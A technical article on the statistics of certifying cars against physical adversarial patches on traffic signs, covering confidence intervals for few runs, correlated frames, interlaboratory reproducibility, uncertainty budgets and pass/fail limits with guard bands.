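An attack with a true success rate of 50% will succeed in all three runs of a three-run test about one time in eight, and fail in all three just as often. A laboratory that measures a success rate of 100% or 0% in three runs therefore has to report which true rates could plausibly have produced that result. It also needs to know how much a second laboratory's result might differ from its own.

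### What three runs can support

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a range of plausible rates for yes/no results. For *x* successes in *n* runs, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the limits of the 95% interval in this form:

$$p_L = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\;x,\;n-x+1) \qquad p_U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\;x+1,\;n-x)$$

Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution, a function most spreadsheets include. If the true rate equalled the lower limit, a result this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. If it equalled the upper limit, a result this low or lower would be equally rare. A laboratory that always uses this method will get an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.

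When all the runs agree, a pocket calculator is enough to find the confidence interval. An attack with a true success rate *p* succeeds three times out of three with probability *p*³. Setting *p*³ to 0.025 gives *p* = 29%, so the interval for three successes in three runs is 29% to 100%. For no successes in three runs, it is 0% to 71%.

| Runs | Interval if the attack always works | Interval if it never works |
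|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 0% to 97.5% |
| 3 | 29% to 100% | 0% to 71% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 0% to 31% |
| 20 | 83% to 100% | 0% to 17% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% | 0% to 12% |

Wang and colleagues tested each of their 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car three times. They write that the statistical significance of each result "cannot be calculated since the variance for each is 0". This is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation of the results, such as the t-test, but exact confidence intervals can be calculated from the counts alone. The interval for the attack's success rate is 0% to 71% for each of the 28 combinations in which it never worked, and 29% to 100% for each of the two in which it always worked.

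The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the measured rate. When the measured rate is 0% or 100%, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss the same problem in small tests of language models and call the result "clearly not right".

An exact test can also compare a single combination with a published rate. FTE's original paper reported 89.8% on other models. If that rate applied to the cars, three failures in a row would have a probability of 0.102³, or about 0.1%. RP2's published rate was only 18.9%, so three failures would occur 53% of the time. Three failures are therefore strong evidence against the published FTE rate and no evidence against the RP2 one. (The comparison is rough, because the published rates count frames and the car tests counted runs.)

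Wang and colleagues also argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the result, because the car gets several chances to detect the sign in each run and the outcome never varied. On a car with sign memory, the display is weak evidence for this, because it looks the same whether the patch failed at one moment or throughout the run. Their three runs still improve on earlier tests of production cars, which they report tried each attack only once.

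Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For three successes in three runs, the Wilson interval is 44% to 100% and the Bayesian interval is 40% to 99%. The exact interval seems better for certification because its coverage is guaranteed even for very few runs, but all three lead to the same conclusion about a three-run test. The laboratories should agree on one method before they start, or they may report different intervals for identical counts.

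### Why 300 frames are not 300 trials

Counting frames instead of runs makes the interval too narrow. Frames from one run tend to succeed or fail together, so after the first few, the rest add little information. If the patch hides the sign in 150 of the 300 frames from ten 30-frame runs, the textbook formula gives 50% ± 6 points, but it assumes that the frames are independent.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two frames of the same run, *m* the number of frames in a run and *σ*² the variance of a single frame's result. The variance of a run's average is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, divided by *m*²:

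$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Independent frames would give a variance of *σ*²/*m*, so dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. With 30 frames per run and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, and the 300 frames are equivalent to 300/27.1, or about 11, independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 19, and even with a correlation of 0.1 to only about 77.

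A faster camera would not help. If the laboratory recorded 300 frames per run and the correlation between frames within a run were 0.9, its 3,000 frames would still be worth only about 11 independent observations. The correlation can be very high in a static scene, such as the one Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded on their rail rig.

Bowyer and colleagues describe a clustered standard error, which uses the data to estimate the effect of correlation between frames in the same run. Suppose the patch hides the sign in every frame of five runs and in no frame of the other five. Treating the frames as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, while the clustered formula gives 15.8, the same as for ten independent yes/no results. But in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on the clustered formula were still too narrow when there was little data. The exact interval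 for five successes in ten runs is 19% to 81%.

The simplest approach is to reduce each run to one number before doing any statistics. If the number is a yes or no, the exact interval applies. If it is the share of frames in which the patch hid the sign, the laboratory can use the Gaffke interval described in *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), which is for the average of values that lie between fixed limits. Its coverage is guaranteed for any number of runs, and it becomes the Clopper-Pearson interval when every value is 0 or 1. Working with whole runs also avoids using the design effect, which can overstate the uncertainty. For example, a patch that always works within 15 metres and never beyond gives the same share of frames in every run, so its average is very repeatable even though the frames within each run are strongly correlated.

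Counting frames also makes patches harder to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises earlier work for using success rates over video frames, because these rates do not allow a fair comparison.

Whole runs can be correlated too. Wang and colleagues' overall success rate of 6.67% comes from 6 successes in 90 runs, which would give an exact interval of 2.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. But the three runs of each combination always agreed, so the data look more like 2 successes in 30 independent trials, with an interval of 0.8% to 22%. Even this interval is too narrow, because many of the combinations share a car or a patch design.

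### From one laboratory to two

In the invented example of Graz and Nagoya, the attack hid the sign in 17 of 20 runs at Graz and 6 of 20 at Nagoya. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 97% and 12% to 54%. They do not overlap, and neither laboratory could have predicted the other's result from its own interval. Each interval covers only random variation between runs. Every run at Graz used the same print and lamps, so its interval does not include the variation that a different print or different lamps would cause.

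ISO's basic model keeps the laboratory's bias *B* apart from the random error *e* of the single measurement. Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, summarise the variances that ISO 5725 derives from it:

$$\sigma_r^2 = V(e) \qquad \sigma_L^2 = V(B) \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

The repeatability variance *σ<sub>r</sub>*² describes the scatter within a laboratory, *σ<sub>L</sub>*² describes the differences between laboratories, and the reproducibility variance *σ<sub>R</sub>*² combines the two.

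The ISO 5725 series was written for quantities such as length or concentration, whose errors are assumed to be normally distributed with the same variance in every laboratory. Yes/no results violate both assumptions. They can only be 0 or 1, and their variance within a laboratory is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), where *p<sub>i</sub>* is that laboratory's true success rate. The variance is 0.25 in a laboratory with a rate of 50% and 0.09 in one with a rate of 90%. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Statistical Analysis for Evaluating the Precision of Binary Measurement Methods* (2024), a draft adoption of the ISO technical report ISO/TR 27877, calls the series "not suitable mathematically" for such data and introduces five other methods.

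Takeshita and Suzuki show that, for a single yes/no result, the reproducibility variance always equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate over all laboratories. At an average of 50%, the variance is 0.25 whether every laboratory has a rate of 50% or half of them always succeed and the other half always fail. A certification body therefore has to report *σ<sub>L</sub>* separately, because it cannot distinguish perfect agreement from complete disagreement using *σ<sub>R</sub>* alone.

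The following case uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. The average success rate is 50%, the standard deviation between laboratories is 10 points, and each laboratory makes 20 runs. The standard deviation of one laboratory's rate from the luck of the runs is √(0.25/20), or 11.2 points. Two results from the same laboratory should then differ by no more than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 11.2 \approx 31 \text{ points}$$

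in 95% of cases. The √2 is there because both results vary. For two different laboratories, the standard deviation of each result is √(11.2² + 10²), or 15 points, and the limit rises to about 42 points. (The exact within-laboratory variance is slightly lower, because the laboratories' rates are not all 50%. This reduces the limits to about 30 and 41.)

| Runs per laboratory | Largest usual difference, same laboratory | Largest usual difference, two laboratories |
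|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 points | 52 points |
| 20 | 31 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 34 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 31 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 28 points |

Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 100 more than halves the difference within a laboratory but reduces the difference between laboratories only from 42 points to 31. No number of runs would reduce it below 28. The design effect shows the same limit. The correlation between two runs from one laboratory is *σ<sub>L</sub>*²/*σ<sub>R</sub>*², here 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so a single laboratory's result, however many runs it makes, can never be more precise than the average of one run from each of 1/0.04 = 25 laboratories.

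Nobody has measured *σ<sub>L</sub>* for a patch test, so the 10 points could be far too low or too high. The large gaps between the results of published attacks and those of their rebuilt versions do not settle this, because the groups that rebuilt the attacks also changed the patches or the models.

### Building an uncertainty budget

A laboratory can estimate part of *σ<sub>L</sub>* before other laboratories take part by drawing up an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of variation, the size of its effect on the result, and the combined total. For a patch test, each effect should be given in percentage points of success rate, not in lux or Delta E.

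To estimate the uncertainty from lighting, for example, the laboratory sets the lamps to the middle of the permitted range, measures the success rate on the reference model, then repeats this at both edges. If the rate changes by 8.7 percentage points in either direction, and every value within that span is equally likely, the standard deviation is the half-width divided by √3, or 5 points. For the print, the laboratory can test articles from several batches, calculate the variance of their success rates, subtract the variance expected from random variation between runs, and take the square root.

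The figures in this budget are invented.

| Source | How to measure it | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Articles from several batches and printers | 7 points | 49% |
| Light | Lamps at the middle and edges of the range | 5 points | 25% |
| Camera | Several cameras of the same model | 4 points | 16% |
| Placement | Remove and remount the sign, then repeat the approach | 3 points | 9% |

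If the sources are independent, the squares of their contributions add, so the total is √(49 + 25 + 16 + 9), or about 10 points. Halving the variation from printing would reduce the total to 7.9, while eliminating placement errors would only reduce it to 9.5. A laboratory with this uncertainty budget should therefore spend money on better prints before a better positioning system.

The camera line of the uncertainty budget should include differences between cars of the same model if each laboratory tests its own car, but not if all the laboratories test the same one.

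Changing one factor at a time relies on the effects adding up. In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's experiment they did not, because whether their best patch worked under the LED depended on how far the vase stood behind the patch. Testing the bulbs at one distance and then the distances under one bulb could have missed this interaction.

In a factorial experiment, the laboratory instead tests every combination of conditions. Two prints, two light levels, two cameras and two positions give 16 combinations. The laboratory runs each one five times, for a total of 80 runs in random order. To estimate the effect of the print, it subtracts the average result of the 40 runs with print A from that of the 40 runs with print B. It uses the same 80 runs to estimate the effects of light, camera and position. It can also check for interactions, such as a larger difference between the prints in dim light.

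At success rates near 50%, each of these effects would have an uncertainty of about ± 22 percentage points. Using the same 80 runs to test one change at a time would leave 16 runs per setting and an uncertainty of ± 35 points. The factorial design is better, but it still detects only large effects. At Wang and colleagues' pace of about three minutes a run, the 80 runs would also take four hours, too long for daylight to stay steady. A laboratory should therefore do most of this work indoors with the reference model, then check the largest effect on the car, which may react differently to the same changes.

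### Measuring how close the car came to failing

A yes/no result does not show how easily a car recognised a sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car normally recognises a clean stop sign at 40 metres, but with the patch attached recognises it at 12, 13 and 14 metres in three runs. The patch failed to hide the sign in all three, so the exact 95% interval for its success rate is 0% to 71%. The average recognition distance is 13 metres, with a 95% interval of about 10.5 to 15.5 metres. Three runs are therefore enough to show that the patch reduced the recognition distance by about 27 metres.

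In *NHTSA's 2014 Automatic Emergency Braking Test Track Evaluations*, Forkenbrock and Snyder (2015) describe how the US road-safety agency tested one Jeep Grand Cherokee once a month for four months. The tests covered two braking functions in five scenarios, with eight trials each. Forkenbrock and Snyder judged the car by whether it met the minimum performance required by the agency's draft criteria in at least seven of the eight trials.

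That verdict did not depend on the month in any scenario, but the speed measurements drifted somewhat. When the car approached a stationary target at 25 mph and braked by itself, it slowed by an average of 8.2 mph in July, 8.8 in August, 9.0 in September and 9.2 in October. The difference between July and October was statistically significant, but Forkenbrock and Snyder considered it too small to matter in practice. Seven of the ten combinations of function and scenario showed no significant difference between months.

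In another scenario, in which the driver also braked and the car ahead slowed down, the monthly averages stayed between 19.7 and 21.4 mph, but the standard deviation within a month rose from 2.6 mph in July to 5.4 mph in October. A count of passes would not have shown this change either.

The study is evidence of repeatability over several months but not of reproducibility, because it used one car at one test site and the instruments stayed in the car throughout. It suggests that a laboratory should record a continuous measure even if the verdict depends on a yes-or-no result.

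Recognition distance is the more useful choice for a stop sign. If the car never recognises the sign, there is no distance to record, and leaving those runs out would make the patch look weaker than it is. The laboratory has to treat the recognition distance in those runs as shorter than the last distance at which the car could have responded. For speed-limit signs, the laboratory would need data from the car's internal systems, because the dashboards in Wang and colleagues' tests showed a new limit only as the cars passed the sign.

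Detection confidence is easy to get from the reference model, but a production car normally doesn't reveal it. It is also harder to interpret than recognition distance. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't affect whether the sign is detected, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 does. A score of 0.6 may also mean different things on different models. Confidence is best for comparing prints and lamps on one model, and recognition distance is best for comparing how laboratories tested the same car.

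### No comparison between laboratories so far

There appears to be no published interlaboratory comparison of a physical adversarial attack, on vehicles or anything else. In their 2022 survey of physical attacks, Wei and colleagues listed difficulty of reproduction as an open problem, named materials and print quality among the causes, and wrote that the field still had to establish valid reproducibility criteria. The replications published since then have each come from a single group. *Area is all you need* (2023) copied three adversarial clothing patterns from screenshots of figures in the original papers, and lists errors in size, orientation and repetition as possible faults in the copies. A comparison between laboratories has to rule out such errors from the start.

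Emissions testing is a much better model. For the *Particle Measurement Programme (PMP) Light Duty Inter-laboratory Exercise*, nine laboratories in the EU, Korea and Japan tested 16 vehicles between them. One car, a Peugeot 407 called the "golden vehicle", went to all nine, so that differences in its results showed differences between the laboratories. The *Solid sub-23nm particle number emission measurement inter-laboratory comparison exercise* involved ten laboratories and also circulated two reference measuring systems.

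Regulators have used interlaboratory comparisons before finishing a rule. *Particle Number PEMS* describes one from 2015 and 2016, in which the same golden vehicle was sent to seven European laboratories. The results offered guidance for drafting an EU rule on real-driving emissions. Measurements from the portable instruments differed from those of the laboratory reference system by −40% to +40%. Differences in a patch test could be as large at first, and a comparison would reveal them before the regulator set a limit.

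Emissions laboratories, however, measure a continuous quantity, and the visual background does not affect their results. Biometric testing is closer in subject because it covers presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool a biometric sensor with something like a printed face or a mask. *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3) sets out how to test defences against these attacks and report the results. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) is part of a certification programme that has its own accreditation policy for laboratories.

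Biometrics also seems to have no published interlaboratory comparison. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, evaluated software that detects presentation attacks on face recognition, but it ran the tests itself and offline, so the results cannot show how much laboratories differ. The number of biometric laboratories has grown, and Biometric Update's *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources* reports uncertainty about how to understand their evaluations. Biometrics therefore offers a precedent for standard methods and accredited laboratories, but not for showing that different laboratories' results agree.

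Moving the whole test into software would not guarantee agreement either. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that drove the same road in three simulators and failed in two but not the third.

### A comparison for patch tests

The organiser would first choose the articles to circulate, ideally three patches that hide the sign from the reference model in roughly 20%, 50% and 80% of runs, plus a blank control. The laboratories would all agree on a patch that always or never works, so it would not show much about their methods. Each article should carry only a code, so that staff do not know which result to expect.

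The comparison could then proceed in four stages:

1. **Stored images.** Each laboratory runs the reference model on the same set of image files. The outputs should match almost exactly, and any difference points to a software fault.
2. **Circulated articles on the indoor rig.** Each laboratory photographs the articles with a circulated reference camera. The results show the combined effect of light and placement.
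3. **Local prints on the same rig.** Each laboratory prints the master file itself and repeats the measurements. The additional variation comes from printing and mounting.
4. **A golden car on the track.** One car travels to every laboratory with its software updates switched off. Each laboratory makes 20 runs with each of the four articles, which would take about four hours at three minutes a run and should therefore be spread over at least two days.

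The organiser should measure the articles' colours before and after each shipment. The first laboratory should repeat its tests at the end. If its results have changed, the articles or the car may have changed in transit, so the organiser cannot attribute the whole difference between laboratories to the laboratories themselves.

Ten laboratories would be a sensible minimum for estimating the variation between laboratories. If the measured standard deviation between laboratories is 10 points, its 95% interval is about 6 to 29 points with five laboratories, 7 to 18 with ten and 8 to 15 with twenty. These intervals assume normally distributed laboratory biases and ignore random variation between runs, so the true intervals would be wider. With only two laboratories, the upper limit is so high that the estimate is useless. For a fixed total number of runs, adding laboratories is generally better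 than doing more runs at each one.

For yes/no results from *L* laboratories with *n* runs each, Takeshita and Suzuki give an estimate of the variance between laboratories that works out as

$$\hat{\sigma}_L^2 = \frac{\sum_i(\hat{p}_i-\hat{p})^2}{L-1} - \frac{\sum_i \hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)}{L(n-1)}$$

where *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the measured rate in laboratory *i* and *p̂* the average of these rates. The first term is the observed spread between the laboratories. The second is the spread that the luck of the runs would produce even if all of them had the same true rate.

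They apply it to a study in which ten laboratories each tested food five times for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and the other two each detected it three times out of five, so the average detection rate is 92%. The variance of the laboratories' detection rates is 0.0284. Random variation between tests within a laboratory accounts for 0.0120 of this. The remaining 0.016 is the variance between laboratories, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

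That estimate is less certain than it looks. If all ten laboratories had a true detection rate of 92%, at least two would score three or fewer about 10% of the time. Smaller studies can give even weaker evidence of differences between laboratories. In Takeshita and Suzuki's example from chemical safety, five laboratories got 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0 positive results from three repeats each. If the true rate were 20% at every laboratory, at least one would get two or more positives in 42% of such studies.

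A patch comparison should therefore publish an interval for *σ<sub>L</sub>* as well as the estimate. The formula can give a negative variance when the laboratories agree more closely than chance would predict. The organiser can report this as zero, but a zero would not prove that the laboratories are identical.

The organiser should then compare *σ<sub>L</sub>* with the uncertainty budget. If the budget predicts 10 points and the observed *σ<sub>L</sub>* is 18, sources missing from the budget contribute √(18² − 10²), or about 15 points. Comparing the test stages helps to identify these sources. If the laboratories agree on the rig but not on the track, the likely causes are daylight, the approach or the car's reaction to its surroundings.

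A certifier will also want to know how often the laboratories reach the same verdict. If seven of ten laboratories fail the golden car and three pass it, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of laboratories agree, 21 on a fail and 3 on a pass. Two laboratories chosen at random would therefore agree only 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. This figure depends on how close the car is to the limit, so the comparison should ideally include a second car whose vulnerability differs from the first.

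A laboratory whose result differs greatly from the others should look for the reason before anyone removes its data. If it finds a mistake, such as a sign mounted upside down, the organiser can exclude the result and note why. If it followed the method correctly, its result should be included in the estimate of *σ<sub>L</sub>*, since a real certification programme would include laboratories like it.

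### What accreditation requires

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers much of this work in general terms. It requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed itself, to identify what contributes to its measurement uncertainty, and to evaluate that uncertainty. Where the method does not allow a rigorous evaluation, an estimate based on theory or practical experience is enough. Instruments that affect the result, such as the lux meter and the spectrophotometer here, must have calibrations traceable to recognised references. Records must be complete enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original.

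The standard also requires laboratories to compare their performance with that of other laboratories, through proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons, where these are available and appropriate. No such comparison seems to be available for patch tests, so a laboratory could meet this requirement without ever checking its results against another's. Graz and Nagoya could both be accredited for the same written method, keep flawless records and continue to report 17 and 6 successes out of 20 for the same car.

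## Setting a pass/fail limit

Whether two laboratories reach the same verdict depends partly on the pass/fail limit. The invented car tested in Graz and Nagoya had 3 recognitions in 20 runs in one city and 14 in 20 in the other. It fails in one city and passes in the other with a limit of 50%, but fails in both with a limit of 90%.

### A German audit with a 90% limit

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example of a pass/fail limit. The team, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT, proposed 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and tried three of them on a traffic-sign classifier. They trained the classifier, a common design called ResNet-18, on 43 types of German sign.

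One of the three requirements was that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error, whether bad weather or an attack caused the error. The team measured performance by accuracy and required more than 90%. With simulated heavy rain on 2,580 pictures, the classifier reached about 79% and failed. It failed again at about 21% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a digital attack that alters a picture in many small steps while keeping the change within a fixed limit.

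Two laboratories would probably agree on both verdicts, because 79% and 21% are far from 90%. The rule has no confidence level or guard band, which would matter for a result closer to the limit. An accuracy of 90.5% on 2,580 pictures would pass, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 89.4% to 91.6%, even if all the pictures were independent.

Averaging over all the signs can also hide complete failure on a few of them. If the 2,580 pictures were spread evenly over the 43 signs, there were 60 of each. A classifier could then misread every picture of four signs, including the stop sign, and still score 39/43, or 90.7%. A vehicle test therefore needs a separate limit for each safety-relevant sign.

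The audit also omits the number and size of the attack steps, although it gives a budget of 0.3. PGD usually gets stronger with more steps. If the budget is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 76 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, nearly five times the largest change that Kurakin and colleagues allowed. Another laboratory could follow the description and get a very different accuracy.

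Alagarswamy and colleagues give the 90% figure only as an example and leave the actual figure to experts in each application. They write that physical attacks are a larger threat than digital ones like PGD, and that testing against them is more important. They planned to test with real hardware next.

### The follow-up project

BSI funded a second project, AIMobilityAudit, with ZF and TÜViT. According to the trade news site B2B Cyber Security, the project was to produce concrete test criteria by September 2024. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a blog post by the consultancy ADVISORI, describes the outcome as a process for deriving and evaluating such criteria, and says large gaps remain in verifiable requirements. Neither source gives a success rate measured on a real car or a limit for physical attacks.

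In January 2025, BSI submitted a technical guideline, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), to the UN working party on automated vehicles. It probably came out of AIMobilityAudit, since BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the first project's results as a step towards a technical guideline. The working party's agenda, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, lists the guideline next to a paper on certifying automated transport systems that contain AI. Both were listed for an exchange of views, which does not make either a rule.

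BSI has since moved on to A5, a general framework for auditing AI. It published a draft in July 2026 and took comments until the end of August, according to usd's *A5* (2026). A general framework could specify what evidence an auditor should ask for, but a patch test would still need its own numerical limits.

### What the rules require

None of the rules and standards that a carmaker has to consider in 2026 appears to set a numerical limit for physical adversarial attacks. They mostly regulate how the manufacturer manages risk.

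UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to all newly produced cars in the EU since July 2024. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires a certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and lists threats and matching countermeasures in an annex. The manufacturer must assess those threats and any other relevant risk, and test its defences sufficiently before approval. An approval authority could therefore ask about patches on signs, but the regulation lets the manufacturer and the authority decide what counts as sufficient. In a 2023 presentation, BSI said the important automotive regulations largely lack features specific to AI.

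Manufacturers commonly use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. *Automotive Cyber Security*, a position paper from the German carmakers' association VDA, explains that the standard supports the management system that the regulation requires. Engineers using the standard rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, and treat the risk accordingly. Two companies could rate the same patch differently, particularly because published success rates vary so much.

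ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives manufacturers a framework for arguing that an AI component in a road vehicle is safe enough for its purpose. The manufacturer still has to choose and justify the performance target.

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the newest rules, a global technical regulation for self-driving cars, on 24 June 2026. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety processes, carry out credible tests and give structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world tests among the requirements, so a manufacturer could submit a patch test as part of its evidence.

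A parallel text, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals. In a July 2026 notice, the United Nations gave member countries six months to object before the regulation counts as adopted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told a UN session in March that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The group expects to finish its next amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so there is time to add a patch test if anyone can show that it works. These rules would not cover a car that only displays speed limits to a human driver.

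The EU's AI Act affects vehicles mainly through later vehicle legislation. In February 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that no such legislation was available yet, but that its drafters would have to take the Act's provisions into account. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates do not give carmakers a robustness test, because the details have to come from the vehicle legislation.

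A numerical limit may not come soon. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, and one proposal before the group would regulate AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements. The operators of a certification scheme would have to set their own limit if they want one now.

### How many runs a limit needs

Suppose a scheme requires a car to recognise the patched sign in at least 90% of runs, and wants 95% confidence in a pass. The simplest plan allows no failures. A car with a true recognition rate of exactly 90% gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, so the laboratory needs the smallest *n* for which

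$$0.9^n \le 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} = 28.4$$

The calculation gives 29 runs, or 59 if the required rate is 95% and 299 if it is 99%. At three minutes a run, 299 runs would take about 15 hours, not counting control runs.

Passing 29 runs in a row is hard even for a good car. A car with a true pass rate of 98% per run passes all 29 with probability 0.98<sup>29</sup>, or 56%, so it fails the test 44% of the time. To pass the test 95% of the time, a car would need a true pass rate of 99.8% per run. If two laboratories each test the 98% car once, they reach different verdicts in 2 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 49% of cases, even if their prints, lamps and tracks are identical.

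Allowing a few failures helps, as long as the laboratory makes more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | A 90% car passes | A 95% car fails | A 98% car fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 77% | 44% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 68% | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 59% | 12% |
| 3 | 76 | 4.7% | 53% | 7% |

All four plans give the public the same protection against a 90% car. The longer plans are much more likely to pass a 98% car, and two laboratories testing it under the 76-run plan would disagree only 12% of the time. A 95% car meets the requirement but still fails more often than not under every plan, so manufacturers would have to aim well above the official limit.

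The laboratory has to choose the plan before the first run. If it starts with the 29-run plan but extends to 46 runs after seeing one failure, the 90% car has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7%.

Existing vehicle tests often require much less. The draft US braking criteria that Forkenbrock and Snyder used required success in seven of eight trials. With 95% confidence, that result shows only that the true success rate is at least about 53%. This may be reasonable for a braking test that also measures speed, but it would be weak evidence of resistance to an attack.

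These plans also assume that the runs are independent, but runs made with one print on one afternoon would not be. The laboratory could spread the runs over several sessions and test articles. It would need several sessions anyway if it ran them in blocks with three controls each, because 29 blocks of four runs take nearly six hours.

### Adding a guard band

Running the test more times reduces the effect of chance within one laboratory, but a car could still pass because that laboratory's conditions weaken the patch. A guard band makes the pass limit stricter by a margin that allows for this. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that reports a pass or fail to document its decision rule and consider the risk of a wrong verdict, but it does not specify the size of the margin.

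If the laboratories' biases follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ<sub>L</sub>*, only 5% of laboratories will overstate a car's recognition rate by more than 1.645*σ<sub>L</sub>*. A cautious scheme adds that amount to the required rate:

$$\text{rate to demonstrate} = 90\% + 1.645\,\sigma_L$$

| Standard deviation between laboratories | Rate to demonstrate | Runs without a failure |
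|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 29 |
| 2 points | 93.3% | 44 |
| 3 points | 94.9% | 58 |
| 5 points | 98.2% | 168 |
| 10 points | 106.4% | Impossible |

(Adding both margins in full is slightly stricter than 95% confidence requires. The normal distribution is also a rough assumption near 100%, where differences between laboratories have little room.)

A 90% limit leaves room for a guard band of this kind only if the standard deviation between laboratories is below about 6 points, and nobody has shown that any patch test achieves this. At 10 points, the figure in the earlier invented example, no car could pass. The scheme could lower the limit, improve the test or average the results of several laboratories. Averaging results from four laboratories with independent biases would reduce the standard deviation from 10 points to 5, at four times the cost.

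A continuous measure makes the guard band easier to use, because it has no ceiling at 100%. Suppose a driver at 50 km/h takes one second to react to a displayed stop sign and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 13.9 metres before braking and 19.3 metres while braking, so it has to recognise the sign at least 33.2 metres away. If a laboratory's average recognition distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres, including the differences between laboratories, the guard band is 3.3 metres, and the car passes if its average is at least 36.5 metres. The scheme would also need a rule for single runs, because an average of 36.5 metres could include a run in which the car never recognised the sign.

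Any guard band on this side of the limit protects road users but can fail cars that meet the required rate. A scheme could reduce these failures by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results between the required rate and the guarded one, and sending those cars to a second laboratory. The second result should be combined with the first, because replacing the first would give the manufacturer another chance to pass.

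### An absolute limit or a difference from the control

The 90% limit in these examples is an absolute minimum for how often the car recognises the patched sign. A scheme could instead limit how much lower the recognition rate is with the adversarial patch than with a blank one. The table applies both rules to three invented cars, and then to the third car again with a faded print. The percentages are true recognition rates, so chance does not affect the results.

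| Car | Blank patch | Adversarial patch | At least 90% with the adversarial patch | At most 10 points below the blank patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 94% | Pass | Pass |
| B | 70% | 68% | Fail | Pass |
| C | 99% | 80% | Fail | Fail |
| C, faded print | 99% | 95% | Pass | Pass |

Car B misses nearly a third of signs with stickers on them, whether the sticker is plain or carries the computed pattern. It passes the difference rule because the pattern causes almost no additional misses. The difference is the right measure of vulnerability to adversarial patterns in particular, but missing a stop sign is equally dangerous with either kind of sticker, so a scheme that used only the difference would approve unsafe cars.

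Measuring a difference between two recognition rates also takes more runs than measuring one rate, because both measured rates vary. Suppose a car's true recognition rate for the sign is 95% with either patch. The laboratory would need about 59 runs with each patch to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the adversarial patch lowers the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

The absolute limit should therefore decide the verdict, and the control should show the manufacturer whether to blame the pattern or the covered area.

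### A reference model on the same day

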